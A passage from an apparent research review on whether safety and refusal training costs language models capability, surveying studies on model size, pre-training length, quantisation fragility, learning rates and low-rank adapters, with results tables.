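A direct test would train two networks of the same size for the same number of steps on the same ordinary text. Mixed in with that text, one network would get a small set of random facts repeated many times, and the other would get so many different facts that its storage levelled off. The number of steps has to match because longer training might make a network more fragile even if it weren't full. Researchers would first check that both networks refused harmful requests equally often. They would then use reinforcement learning to bring both to the same high refusal rate, and measure how much KL divergence this took and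 how much skill each network lost.

If the two networks gave matching results, being full would have made no difference at that size. If the full network needed a larger change, or lost more capability for the same KL divergence, capacity would matter at least indirectly. Training a third network on the full network's data, with the refusals mixed in from the start, would then help show whether the extra loss was displacement or interference.

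## Whether larger models lose less

Comparing models of different sizes is a rougher test of whether spare capacity matters, but researchers have already done it several times. If safety training displaces capabilities because the network is full, a larger model should lose less capability from the same safety training, since the same refusals take up a smaller share of its capacity.

Some studies find that larger models lose less capability, some find that they lose more, and the broadest recent study finds no consistent trend. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies trained their models and measured capability loss.

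### Early results from Anthropic

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* compared seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers began every task with the same prompt, which contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant gives polite and accurate help. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did much worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better.

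A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the small models can't have forgotten how to program. The researchers thought the prompt confused them. They also trained the models to behave as if the prompt were always there, which does change the weights. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, this training caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. Changing the format of the test affected the scores far more than the training did.

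Bai, Jones and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of seven sizes over the same range (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Crowdworkers either asked the models for help or tried to provoke harmful answers, and compared the answers in pairs. The training therefore taught refusals as well as helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. When the tests gave no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. When the tests included worked examples, the two largest models scored about the same before and after RLHF. The study reports these accuracies only in graphs, but it puts the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. Programming scores followed the same pattern in models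 given extra Python training before RLHF.

This result fits the full-network explanation well. Bai and colleagues used the pre-training recipe from the earlier Anthropic study, which trained every model on 400 billion tokens, or about 30,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than 8 for the largest. After training on 17,000 tokens per parameter, Marek and colleagues' network could not improve its Spanish without losing English, so the smallest Anthropic models may well have been full too.

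But the small models also had a worse training signal. Almost all the human judgements were about answers from models with 52 billion parameters, so the reward model had little training on the kind of text that small models write. Training was also less stable in small models, and the researchers had to stop some runs early. Bai and colleagues mention the source of the judgements as a possible reason for the difference between sizes.

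The gains in the large models may also hide losses. An untuned model often does badly on a test because it fails to infer what kind of answer is required, and RLHF helps with that. Worked examples help too, which would explain why the gain disappeared when the tests included them. In programming, a prompt with a couple of worked examples improved the untuned 52-billion-parameter model slightly more than RLHF did. So an alignment bonus doesn't show that a model kept all its capabilities.

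Bai and colleagues also trained reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time. This is a better test of capacity, because neither skill was there first for the other to damage. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion. This is what we would expect if the smallest model had too little room for both skills. Bai and colleagues suggest instead that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, which is closer to the overlap explanation. The experiment tested only models that grade answers, so the result may not hold for models that write them.

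### The largest GPT-3 model lost the most

OpenAI's results from the same year point the other way. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of three sizes, with and without mixing some of the original pre-training text into RLHF. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the original GPT-3 model, on tests that included worked examples:

| Test | RLHF alone: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With pre-training text: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
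|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| French-to-English translation | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

With RLHF alone, the largest model lost the most on all four tests and the middle one lost the least. The largest model had started with higher scores, but it also lost the largest share of its starting score on every test. On SQuAD it lost 26%, compared with 18% for the smallest model.

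A full network probably did not cause this loss. Ouyang and colleagues put the largest model's pre-training computation at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, the model trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. Marek and colleagues' small network had trained on ten times as many tokens per parameter and still learned Spanish without getting worse at English.

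The training also gave the model very little to store. The 13,000 example answers come to 5.2 million bits at the earlier estimate of 400 bits per answer. The usual reinforcement learning run had 256,000 episodes, which add about 2 million bits at 8 bits per reward. The total is 0.002% of what a model with 175 billion parameters can hold at 2 bits per parameter, yet the model lost almost 18 points on SQuAD.

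Mixing in pre-training text removed nearly all of that loss without changing the size of the network, so most of the loss was interference. The same mixing strength worked well at every size from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Mixing was less effective on tests without worked examples, where the largest model still lost 12 points on DROP.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not fix the losses, and it greatly reduced the reward the model earned. The penalty covers only the training prompts, and this result is evidence against relying on strengthening it alone to prevent forgetting.

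The table shows that a much larger network can lose more capability than a smaller one under the same kind of training. It can't show how much refusals reduce capabilities at each size, because this training put helpfulness first.

### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic evidence that larger models forget less in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pre-trained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text. Pre-training text made up as much as 5% of the training mixture. In all, they made 1,500 runs.

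They measured forgetting by the model's loss on pre-training text, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Fine-tuning raises this loss. They took each measurement at the point where the model was best at predicting unseen text of the new kind. The results fit this formula:

L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

- L₀ is the loss on pre-training text before fine-tuning, and L is the loss afterwards.
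- D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data. More data means more training before the model reaches its best point, so it drifts further. The exponent β sets how fast forgetting grows with D.
- N is the number of parameters, and α sets how fast forgetting falls as the model grows.
- p is the fraction of pre-training text in the mixture, and B sets how much it helps.
- A is a constant that sets the overall amount of forgetting for each kind of text.
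- E is a small rise in loss that remains however large the model is. Bethune and colleagues explain it by the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pre-training and so undoes some of the final improvement.

For scientific papers, the fitted values are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens of papers, the formula gives these rises in loss:

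| Parameters | No pre-training text | 1% pre-training text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Doubling the size of the model cuts the middle term of the formula by 40%. Adding 1% of pre-training text multiplies N by 1 + 544 × 0.01, or 6.4, so it prevents as much forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger. For mathematics problems, where B is 9,135, the same 1% has the effect of making the model 92 times larger. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pre-training text by its best point.

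Bethune and colleagues' results are evidence against their suggestion that small models forget more because they have to divide their capacity between the old text and the new. When they mixed 1% pre-training text into the fine-tuning data, a model with 41 million parameters avoided about two-thirds of the rise in loss, and the mixing had little effect on how well models learned the new text. The small model therefore had enough capacity to keep most of what it would otherwise have lost.

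Forgetting also seems to grow too slowly with the amount of new text for displacement to explain it. If new text displaced old text bit for bit, doubling the new text should roughly double forgetting. But β lies between 0.10 and 0.48 for the 12 kinds of text, so doubling the new text raises the middle term by only 7% to 39%. This argument isn't conclusive, because a model doesn't memorise all its training text, and twice as much text may not contain twice as much to learn.

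In the largest model, the learning rate matters as much as any other factor. When fine-tuning includes no pre-training text, 0.06 of the model's 0.11 rise in loss comes from E. A developer could mistake that part for an effect of learning something new, but the formula predicts it even when the model is fine-tuned only on its old data.

Bethune and colleagues also report that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pre-training. This figure makes more sense as a share of training effort than as a share of the improvement in loss. A model that guesses at random among their 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4, and pre-training lowers that by several points, so a rise of 0.68 undoes only a small part of the improvement. But loss falls quickly at the start of pre-training and very slowly near the end, so a small rise can correspond to a large share of the training.

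These results cover only models with at most 1.27 billion parameters that learned to continue ordinary text. A set of 4,000 refusals contains about 800,000 tokens, which is within the range that Bethune and colleagues tested. But A, α and β may be quite different for refusals, and nobody appears to have fitted them to refusal data.

### When larger models have more to lose

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that forgetting got worse with size. They took four BLOOMZ models with between 1.1 billion and 7.1 billion parameters and trained each of them on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. After each task they tested the models on knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Their measure of forgetting is

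FG = average of (R₀ − R_m)/R₀ × 100%

where R₀ is the model's score on a test at the start and R_m is its score after m tasks. The average runs over all the tests in a group and all five stages of training. For knowledge, forgetting rose steadily with size, from 9.5% to 10.7%, 14.6% and 18.4%.

The knowledge test offers four possible answers to each question, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, and the largest fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both finished close to chance, and the largest lost more because it was the only one that started well above chance. Luo and colleagues offer this explanation.

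Reading comprehension is a better guide, because all four models started well above chance. This test also has four possible answers, so we can subtract 25 points from each score and work out how much of the rest each model lost:

| Parameters | Score before | Score after all five tasks | Forgetting (FG) | Share of score above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
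| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

The smallest model forgot the least by the published measure, but it lost the largest share of its above-chance score. The finding that larger models forget more therefore depends on how forgetting is calculated from the same scores.

Other comparisons in the study suggest that a model's earlier training matters more than its size. LLaMA and Alpaca both have 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca is LLaMA after instruction tuning on 52,000 examples. They began with similar scores, but after the five writing tasks, forgetting on reasoning was 31.3% for LLaMA and only 7.6% for Alpaca. Their forgetting also differed widely on knowledge and reading comprehension. Size can't explain these differences. Most of LLaMA's forgetting happened on the first task, perhaps because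 it still had to learn how to follow instructions.

Developers usually train a model to follow instructions before or alongside safety training, so Alpaca is probably the better guide to what they would see. But earlier instruction tuning evidently doesn't protect every model. BLOOMZ forgot more than BLOOM, the model it came from, though it also started with higher scores.

### Models with up to 80 billion parameters

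In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on legal and medical data. The models had between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters, and all had already been through instruction tuning. They are newer than the models discussed above, and the largest is bigger than any of those except the largest GPT-3. Some versions were trained with SFT, some with DPO, and some with SFT followed by DPO.

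They measured far more than test accuracy, using 28 existing benchmarks in three groups:

- What a model can do, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- What it will do by default, such as whether it answers a question, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
- How it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using software tools and citing sources.

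Ordinary benchmarks miss some of these changes. After legal training, Qwen's 80-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on general knowledge and following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size. Shenfeld and colleagues' results agree: when Qwen models learned chemistry, the trade-off was the same at 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. However, some losses occurred mainly in the small and medium models, including losses in mathematics, answer coverage and keeping to a required format. The smaller the model, the more its ability to cite sources declined.

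Model family and training method made clearer differences than size did. After SFT on legal data, answers became 39% less wordy in Gemma models and 36% less wordy in Llama models, but only 3% in Qwen models. In a comparison on matched data, SFT caused an average loss of 12.7% and DPO a loss of 2.7%.

The seven models come from three families, an average of little more than two sizes per family, so differences between families could easily hide a moderate effect of size. Qwen's 80-billion-parameter model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size isn't directly comparable with that of the others.

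The second group of measures has little to do with capacity. A model that starts giving shorter answers could presumably still write long ones if asked. Thede and colleagues count such a change as forgetting when it makes a model less useful, which is reasonable for a company choosing a model. But only losses in the first group, and perhaps some in the third, could indicate that a network had run out of capacity, so an overall average of the three groups can't test that explanation.

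### Why the studies disagree

Whether larger models lose less can depend on how the loss is measured. When Sun and colleagues safety-trained Qwen models with ordinary SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model lost more points on instruction following than the 0.5-billion-parameter model (7.0 versus 5.4), but a smaller share of its starting score (11% versus 24%).

The right way to count depends on the purpose. Users care how many more answers will be wrong, so points are the natural measure for them. For a theory of capacity, the share of the model's skill that is lost is more relevant, but nobody knows how to convert a test score into bits. One reason to prefer the measure that Bethune and colleagues used, the loss on pre-training text, is that it avoids the problem of guessing. But it is an average over all the text, so a model could lose a rare skill completely while barely changing the average.

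The studies also stopped training at different points. Luo and colleagues trained every BLOOMZ model for three passes through the data at the same learning rate. If the larger models needed less training to learn a writing task, the extra training may have only damaged their existing capabilities. Bethune and colleagues stopped training each model at its own best point, which avoids much of this problem. The different stopping points could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, although the studies also used different models, data and tests.

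The small Anthropic models were also pre-trained on thousands of times as many tokens per parameter as the large ones, while Bethune and colleagues kept that ratio roughly constant. A trend with size in the Anthropic models could therefore come from having more parameters or from having less training text per parameter. Forgetting still fell with size in Bethune and colleagues' models, so the amount of text per parameter can't be the whole reason. But that trend fits the rival explanations as well as it fits a shortage of capacity.

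Most of the later studies trained models on legal and medical material, writing tasks or new kinds of text, not on safety. Among the researchers who compared model sizes, only Bai and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained models to handle harmful requests, and Bai and colleagues combined this with training for helpfulness. There is therefore little evidence that larger models lose less from safety training, and most of it comes from a study in which the small models had a worse teacher.

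### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

For a fair comparison, researchers would need to pre-train two series of models from the same family. In one, every model would train on the same text, and in the other, the amount of text would grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If larger models had a much bigger advantage in the first series, the amount of text per parameter would matter as well as size. Researchers would also have to measure how much each model had stored to tell whether the small models were full or only fragile.

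Every model would then have to refuse the same share of unseen harmful requests and wrongly refuse the same share of harmless ones. Training them all on the same safety data wouldn't ensure this. Meta, for example, gave the smallest Llama 3 model a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to make it comparably safe. If the refusal rates weren't matched, a small model might seem to keep its skills only because it had barely learned to refuse.

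To test whether larger models lose less, researchers would have to make the training suit each size equally well, with its own learning rate and a reward model trained on answers from models of that size. They would also need several runs at each size, and tests on which even the smallest model starts well above chance. They could then report the loss both in points and as a share of the score above chance, and count refusals of harmless test questions separately from wrong answers.

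Finally, they would repeat the comparison with a little pre-training text mixed in. If that closes the gap between small and large models, the small ones had enough capacity. If the gap remains whatever the mixture, and also appears in models that learn refusals from the start, limited capacity becomes the most likely cause.

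## Whether longer pre-training makes models easier to damage

Developers can also fill a network by training it on more text without making it larger. If a lack of room causes the alignment tax, a model of fixed size should lose more in fine-tuning the longer its pre-training lasted. But longer pre-training also gives the model more skill to begin with, so after fine-tuning it could still perform better than a model with shorter pre-training.

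### A model that got worse with more text

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. (They are a different team from Springer, Lee and colleagues, who studied curvature.) The model's developers had released copies from different points in its pre-training, and the researchers fine-tuned six of these on Bai and colleagues' helpful-and-harmless data. They used only the preferred answer in each pair, so this was SFT rather than RLHF. For each copy, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval.

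Before fine-tuning, copies of the model pre-trained on more text performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a test of school science. Its overall performance was similar to that of a copy pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. AlpacaEval measures what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so new skills displacing old ones doesn't fully explain the decline.

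Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, which is a dramatic name for a loss of 2% or 3%. They did not find it in OLMo-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, with up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model had seen far less text for its size:

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Worse after longer pre-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | about 3,000 | Yes, beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens |
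| OLMo-2-7B | 3 trillion | about 430 | No |

The larger model would need 21 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, so this result doesn't show that larger models are immune.

Springer and colleagues point out a flaw in the OLMo-1B comparison. All the copies came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later copies had trained at lower learning rates as well as on more text.

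### Adding noise to the weights

To remove that problem, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15 million, 30 million and 90 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each model on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. For the 30-million-parameter model, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

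They then added a small random number to every weight. They set the amount of noise in each layer according to the size of that layer's weights before training, so it was the same regardless of how long pre-training lasted. They measured the damage by perplexity on ordinary web text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The same noise did more damage the longer the pre-training had lasted. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Some invented figures show how it can outweigh the benefit of more text:

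| Pre-training tokens | Perplexity before noise | Rise caused by noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| 32 billion | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 64 billion | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| 128 billion | 24 | 11 | 35 |

The last column falls and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve when plotted. In the real experiments, stronger noise made the curve turn upwards earlier.

### Fine-tuning at fixed learning rates

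Springer and colleagues next replaced the noise with fine-tuning on ten datasets, including mathematics, computer code and short-text classification. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning moved the weights about the same distance however long the pre-training had been. The models with longer pre-training still lost more of their ability to predict web text, and the U-shaped curve appeared again. Higher learning rates made it turn upwards earlier.

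When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model, as a developer normally would, fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks still eventually worsened web-text perplexity by more than longer pre-training had improved it. A smaller learning rate could delay this, but the model then learned the new task less well. Whether overtraining hurts in practice therefore depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pre-training gets longer.

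### Why learning more could make a network fragile

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a very simple network. It multiplies its input by two matrices, each with d rows and d columns, and has to learn a target made up of d features. Feature n has strength σₙ. Training learns the features one at a time, starting with the strongest. If noise with variance γ² then hits every weight, learning feature n changes the expected error by

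2dγ²σₙ − σₙ²

The σₙ² term is the error that learning the feature removes. The other term is the extra damage caused when the weights that carry the feature in one matrix amplify the noise in the other. Learning a feature therefore helps only if its strength is more than 2dγ². If d is 100 and γ² is 0.01, this threshold is 2, so learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the error by 15, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Since training reaches the weak features last, it eventually starts to raise the error.

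But this network has room for all d features, and the harm can begin before it has learned them all. In this theory, progressive sensitivity therefore arises without any shortage of capacity.

Under the theory's assumptions about fine-tuning, the new task needs the same features at different strengths. If a feature has strength σ in pre-training and s in the new task, fully learning the new strength adds (s − σ)² to the error on the old task. When s is more than twice σ, this exceeds the σ² reduction in error that came from learning the feature in pre-training. A penalty on moving away from the pre-trained network reduces the damage. In the simplest case, where the penalty and the new task have equal weight, the damage falls to a quarter, but a quarter of the network's original error on that feature in the new task also remains.

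Springer and colleagues prove that without such a penalty, overtraining is inevitable if the two tasks differ enough. Their result depends on the tasks demanding different outputs for the same input. A language model can refuse a request for a bomb recipe and still translate a French sentence because the inputs differ, so the proof doesn't show that learning to refuse must weaken the model's other skills.

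### Rounding the weights

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantisation, which means rounding its weights to 4 or even 3 bits each. The damage this does is another measure of how fragile a model is.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reported that quantisation does more harm to heavily trained models, and fitted the rise in loss with the formula

rise = C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of pre-training tokens, N is the number of parameters and P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other letters are positive constants. By this formula, more text makes the damage worse and a larger model reduces it. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that in the Pythia family of models, the damage grew with D to the power of 0.53. Doubling the text would then increase the damage by about 45%.

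These results fit the full-network explanation quite well. A network that packs more information into each weight needs those weights to be more precise, so noise and rounding should destroy more of the information it stores. Progressive sensitivity could simply result from the network filling up, in which case the damage should grow steadily as the network learns from more text.

### The role of the learning rate

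Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found a different pattern. They measured rounding damage throughout the training of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. The damage rose early in training, then stayed roughly level until the learning rate began to fall, when it rose sharply. Before that sharp rise, the model had seen about 3,300 tokens per parameter, more than OLMo-1B had seen when its performance declined.

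They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and made several finished versions of it by lowering the learning rate at different points, from roughly 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. All the versions suffered similar rounding damage. When they repeated the experiment from *Scaling Laws for Precision* with its original schedule, in which the learning rate falls throughout training, the damage again grew with the amount of training text. When they instead kept the learning rate constant until a short decline at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter one.

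Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, extended this finding from rounding to forgetting. They fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3 taken from different points in its pre-training, and forgetting rose sharply in copies taken once the pre-training learning rate had started to fall.

Their explanation is that a low learning rate lets a network settle where the loss is more sharply curved. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature h, and each training step is the slope times the learning rate η. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't stay in the bowl. A learning rate of 0.001 rules out curvatures above 2,000, while a rate of 0.0001 allows curvatures up to 20,000. The narrower bowl may have a lower bottom, which means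 better predictions, but its sides are steeper, so the same change in the weights raises the loss more. This limit is only a guide for language models, which are trained by a more complicated method.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that the falling learning rate causes the fragility. Their theory also doesn't fully explain why Springer and colleagues' small models were more fragile when trained on more text, since all of them finished with a learning rate of zero. One possible reason is that a longer run with a gradually falling rate spends more steps at low rates. The amount of text may also matter independently of the learning rate, at least in very small models.

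Curvature can't be the whole mechanism either. For a small update, the damage is approximately

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

But Springer and colleagues found that larger updates, including realistic fine-tuning, did substantially more damage than this formula predicts.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides further evidence that longer pre-training doesn't reliably make language models more stable. It tested how much a small disturbance during fine-tuning changes the final weights. Longer pre-training made small vision models more stable but sometimes made language models less stable.

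### Making the same network less fragile

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found that pre-training with sharpness-aware minimisation greatly reduces forgetting. At each step, this method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, works out the correction needed there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards wide, flat bowls. The group includes several of the researchers who discovered overtraining.

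They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and fine-tuned them on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the loss on pre-training text by 0.5 after ordinary pre-training but by only 0.1 after pre-training with the sharpness-aware method, although the models learned the code equally well. So four-fifths of the forgetting was avoidable without a larger network or less pre-training text.

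Watts and colleagues compared models that predicted pre-training text equally well, and the sharpness-aware ones forgot less. This makes it unlikely that the flatter network forgot less because it had learned less, although models that predict equally well may not store equal amounts of information.

The method also helped a larger model late in its training. Watts and colleagues took a version of OLMo-2-1B pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. Using the sharpness-aware method instead of the usual one for those 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting after mathematics fine-tuning by 31% and the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40%.

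A simpler remedy is never to lower the learning rate during pre-training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points lower than the best model trained with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points higher. A 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens went from 1.5 points behind to 0.7 ahead. These gains are small, and the final scores don't show whether the models learned better or forgot less.

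### Gentler fine-tuning

Developers who start from a fragile model may be able to preserve more of its skills by fine-tuning it at a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues trained four 1-billion-parameter models on the helpful-and-harmless data at various learning rates. Among versions that fitted the training data equally well, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general skills. This suggests that a model can learn just as much in small steps if it trains for long enough. Springer and colleagues allowed at most four passes through the data in their small-model experiments, which may partly explain why they found a drawback to low rates. But Rofin and colleagues measured learning only on the training examples, so the low-rate models might still do worse on new requests.

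*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again fine-tuned OLMo-1B on the same helpful-and-harmless data. One version moved gradually from pre-training text to the new examples, and another mixed in a fixed share of pre-training text throughout. Both resulting models followed instructions well and showed less damage from overtraining than a model switched abruptly to the new data. Much of the original loss was therefore interference caused by the way training moved from one task to the other.

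None of these experiments measured how much skill models lose from refusal training after different lengths of pre-training. The closest study, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), varied how strongly weight decay shrank the weights during pre-training. It then fine-tuned the models on several tasks, including a safety dataset, and scored how harmful their answers were afterwards. Models with more weight decay than usual generally learned the fine-tuning tasks better, including the safety task, sometimes despite predicting pre-training text worse. The study did not measure what the models forgot while learning each task.

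## What low-rank adapters show

Several teams have used low-rank adapters for refusal training, which allows a more direct test. A team can train two copies of a model on the same refusals, updating every weight in one and using a LoRA adapter for the other, and compare how much capability each loses. If the adapter-trained copy refuses as reliably but loses less, full training removed more capability than learning to refuse required.

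### One direction per matrix

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) made this comparison in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They used three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models were versions of Qwen with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters and a version of Llama with 8 billion. Earlier work had found that refusal training made such models considerably worse at reasoning.

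The training data paired each harmful request with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. The researchers ran full fine-tuning for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten, and tested the models after every pass. They measured safety on the 310 harmful requests in StrongReject, and reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP).

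Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but weakened their reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 7-billion-parameter model improved, the Llama model did slightly worse on AIME, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on AIME and programming.

To find out why full fine-tuning cost more, Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how many directions its update used in the 14-billion-parameter model. Ordinary rank counts every direction, however weak, so they used the stable rank:

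stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the strength of the update's strongest direction, σ₂ is that of the next strongest, and so on. An update with 50 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 50. If one direction has a strength of 10 and the other 49 each have a strength of 1, the stable rank is 1.49.

The update from full fine-tuning had a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers. A rank-1 adapter can use only one direction in each matrix, yet it gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Full fine-tuning therefore changed dozens of directions when one was enough. This fits the earlier finding that training 13 parameters can draw out a mathematical skill.

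The adapter didn't need to cover the whole network either. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, which transforms each token's activations separately. Adapters on the MLP alone did as well as adapters on both. In these models the MLP contains three matrices, the up, gate and down projections. An adapter on the up projection alone did about as well as one on all three, and better in programming. Adapters on only the gate or down projection gave worse results.

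Xue and Mirzasoleiman then put adapters on the up projections of only 16 of the model's 48 layers. On AIME and GPQA, adapting layers 17 to 32 worked as well as adapting every layer, and in programming it worked almost as well. Adapting layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 gave a noticeably worse balance between safety and capability. Earlier studies had found the directions that control refusal mostly in the middle layers.

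The comparison may exaggerate the loss of capabilities from full fine-tuning, because both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. That rate is ordinary for LoRA but high for updating every weight of a finished model, so some of the loss could come from large steps rather than the number of directions in which the weights can change. The study also left out disguised harmful requests, so it shows that rank 1 is enough for refusing plain harmful requests but doesn't establish whether it is enough for resisting attacks.

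### Adapters in ordinary chat models

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did test disguised requests, and set the learning rate separately for each method, at 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA. It used four instruction-tuned models without special training in reasoning. The safety data were about 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer.

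They ran full fine-tuning twice, once on the safety data alone and once with 12,000 general examples mixed in. LoRA used only the safety data. The table gives the results for SFT. Attack success is the share of jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak set that succeed. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, MMLU tests general knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
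|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before safety training | 18.3 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | Full, with general data | 15.3 | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.5 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before safety training | 40.1 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | Full, with general data | 16.3 | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
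| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Before safety training | 56.7 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.0 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | Full, with general data | 29.4 | 5.83 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.2 | 6.20 | 53.4 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Before safety training | 29.6 | 8.17 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.1 | 7.07 | 45.2 | 59.4 |
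| | Full, with general data | 14.5 | 7.24 | 74.7 | 65.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 6.1 | 7.97 | 73.3 | 71.0 |

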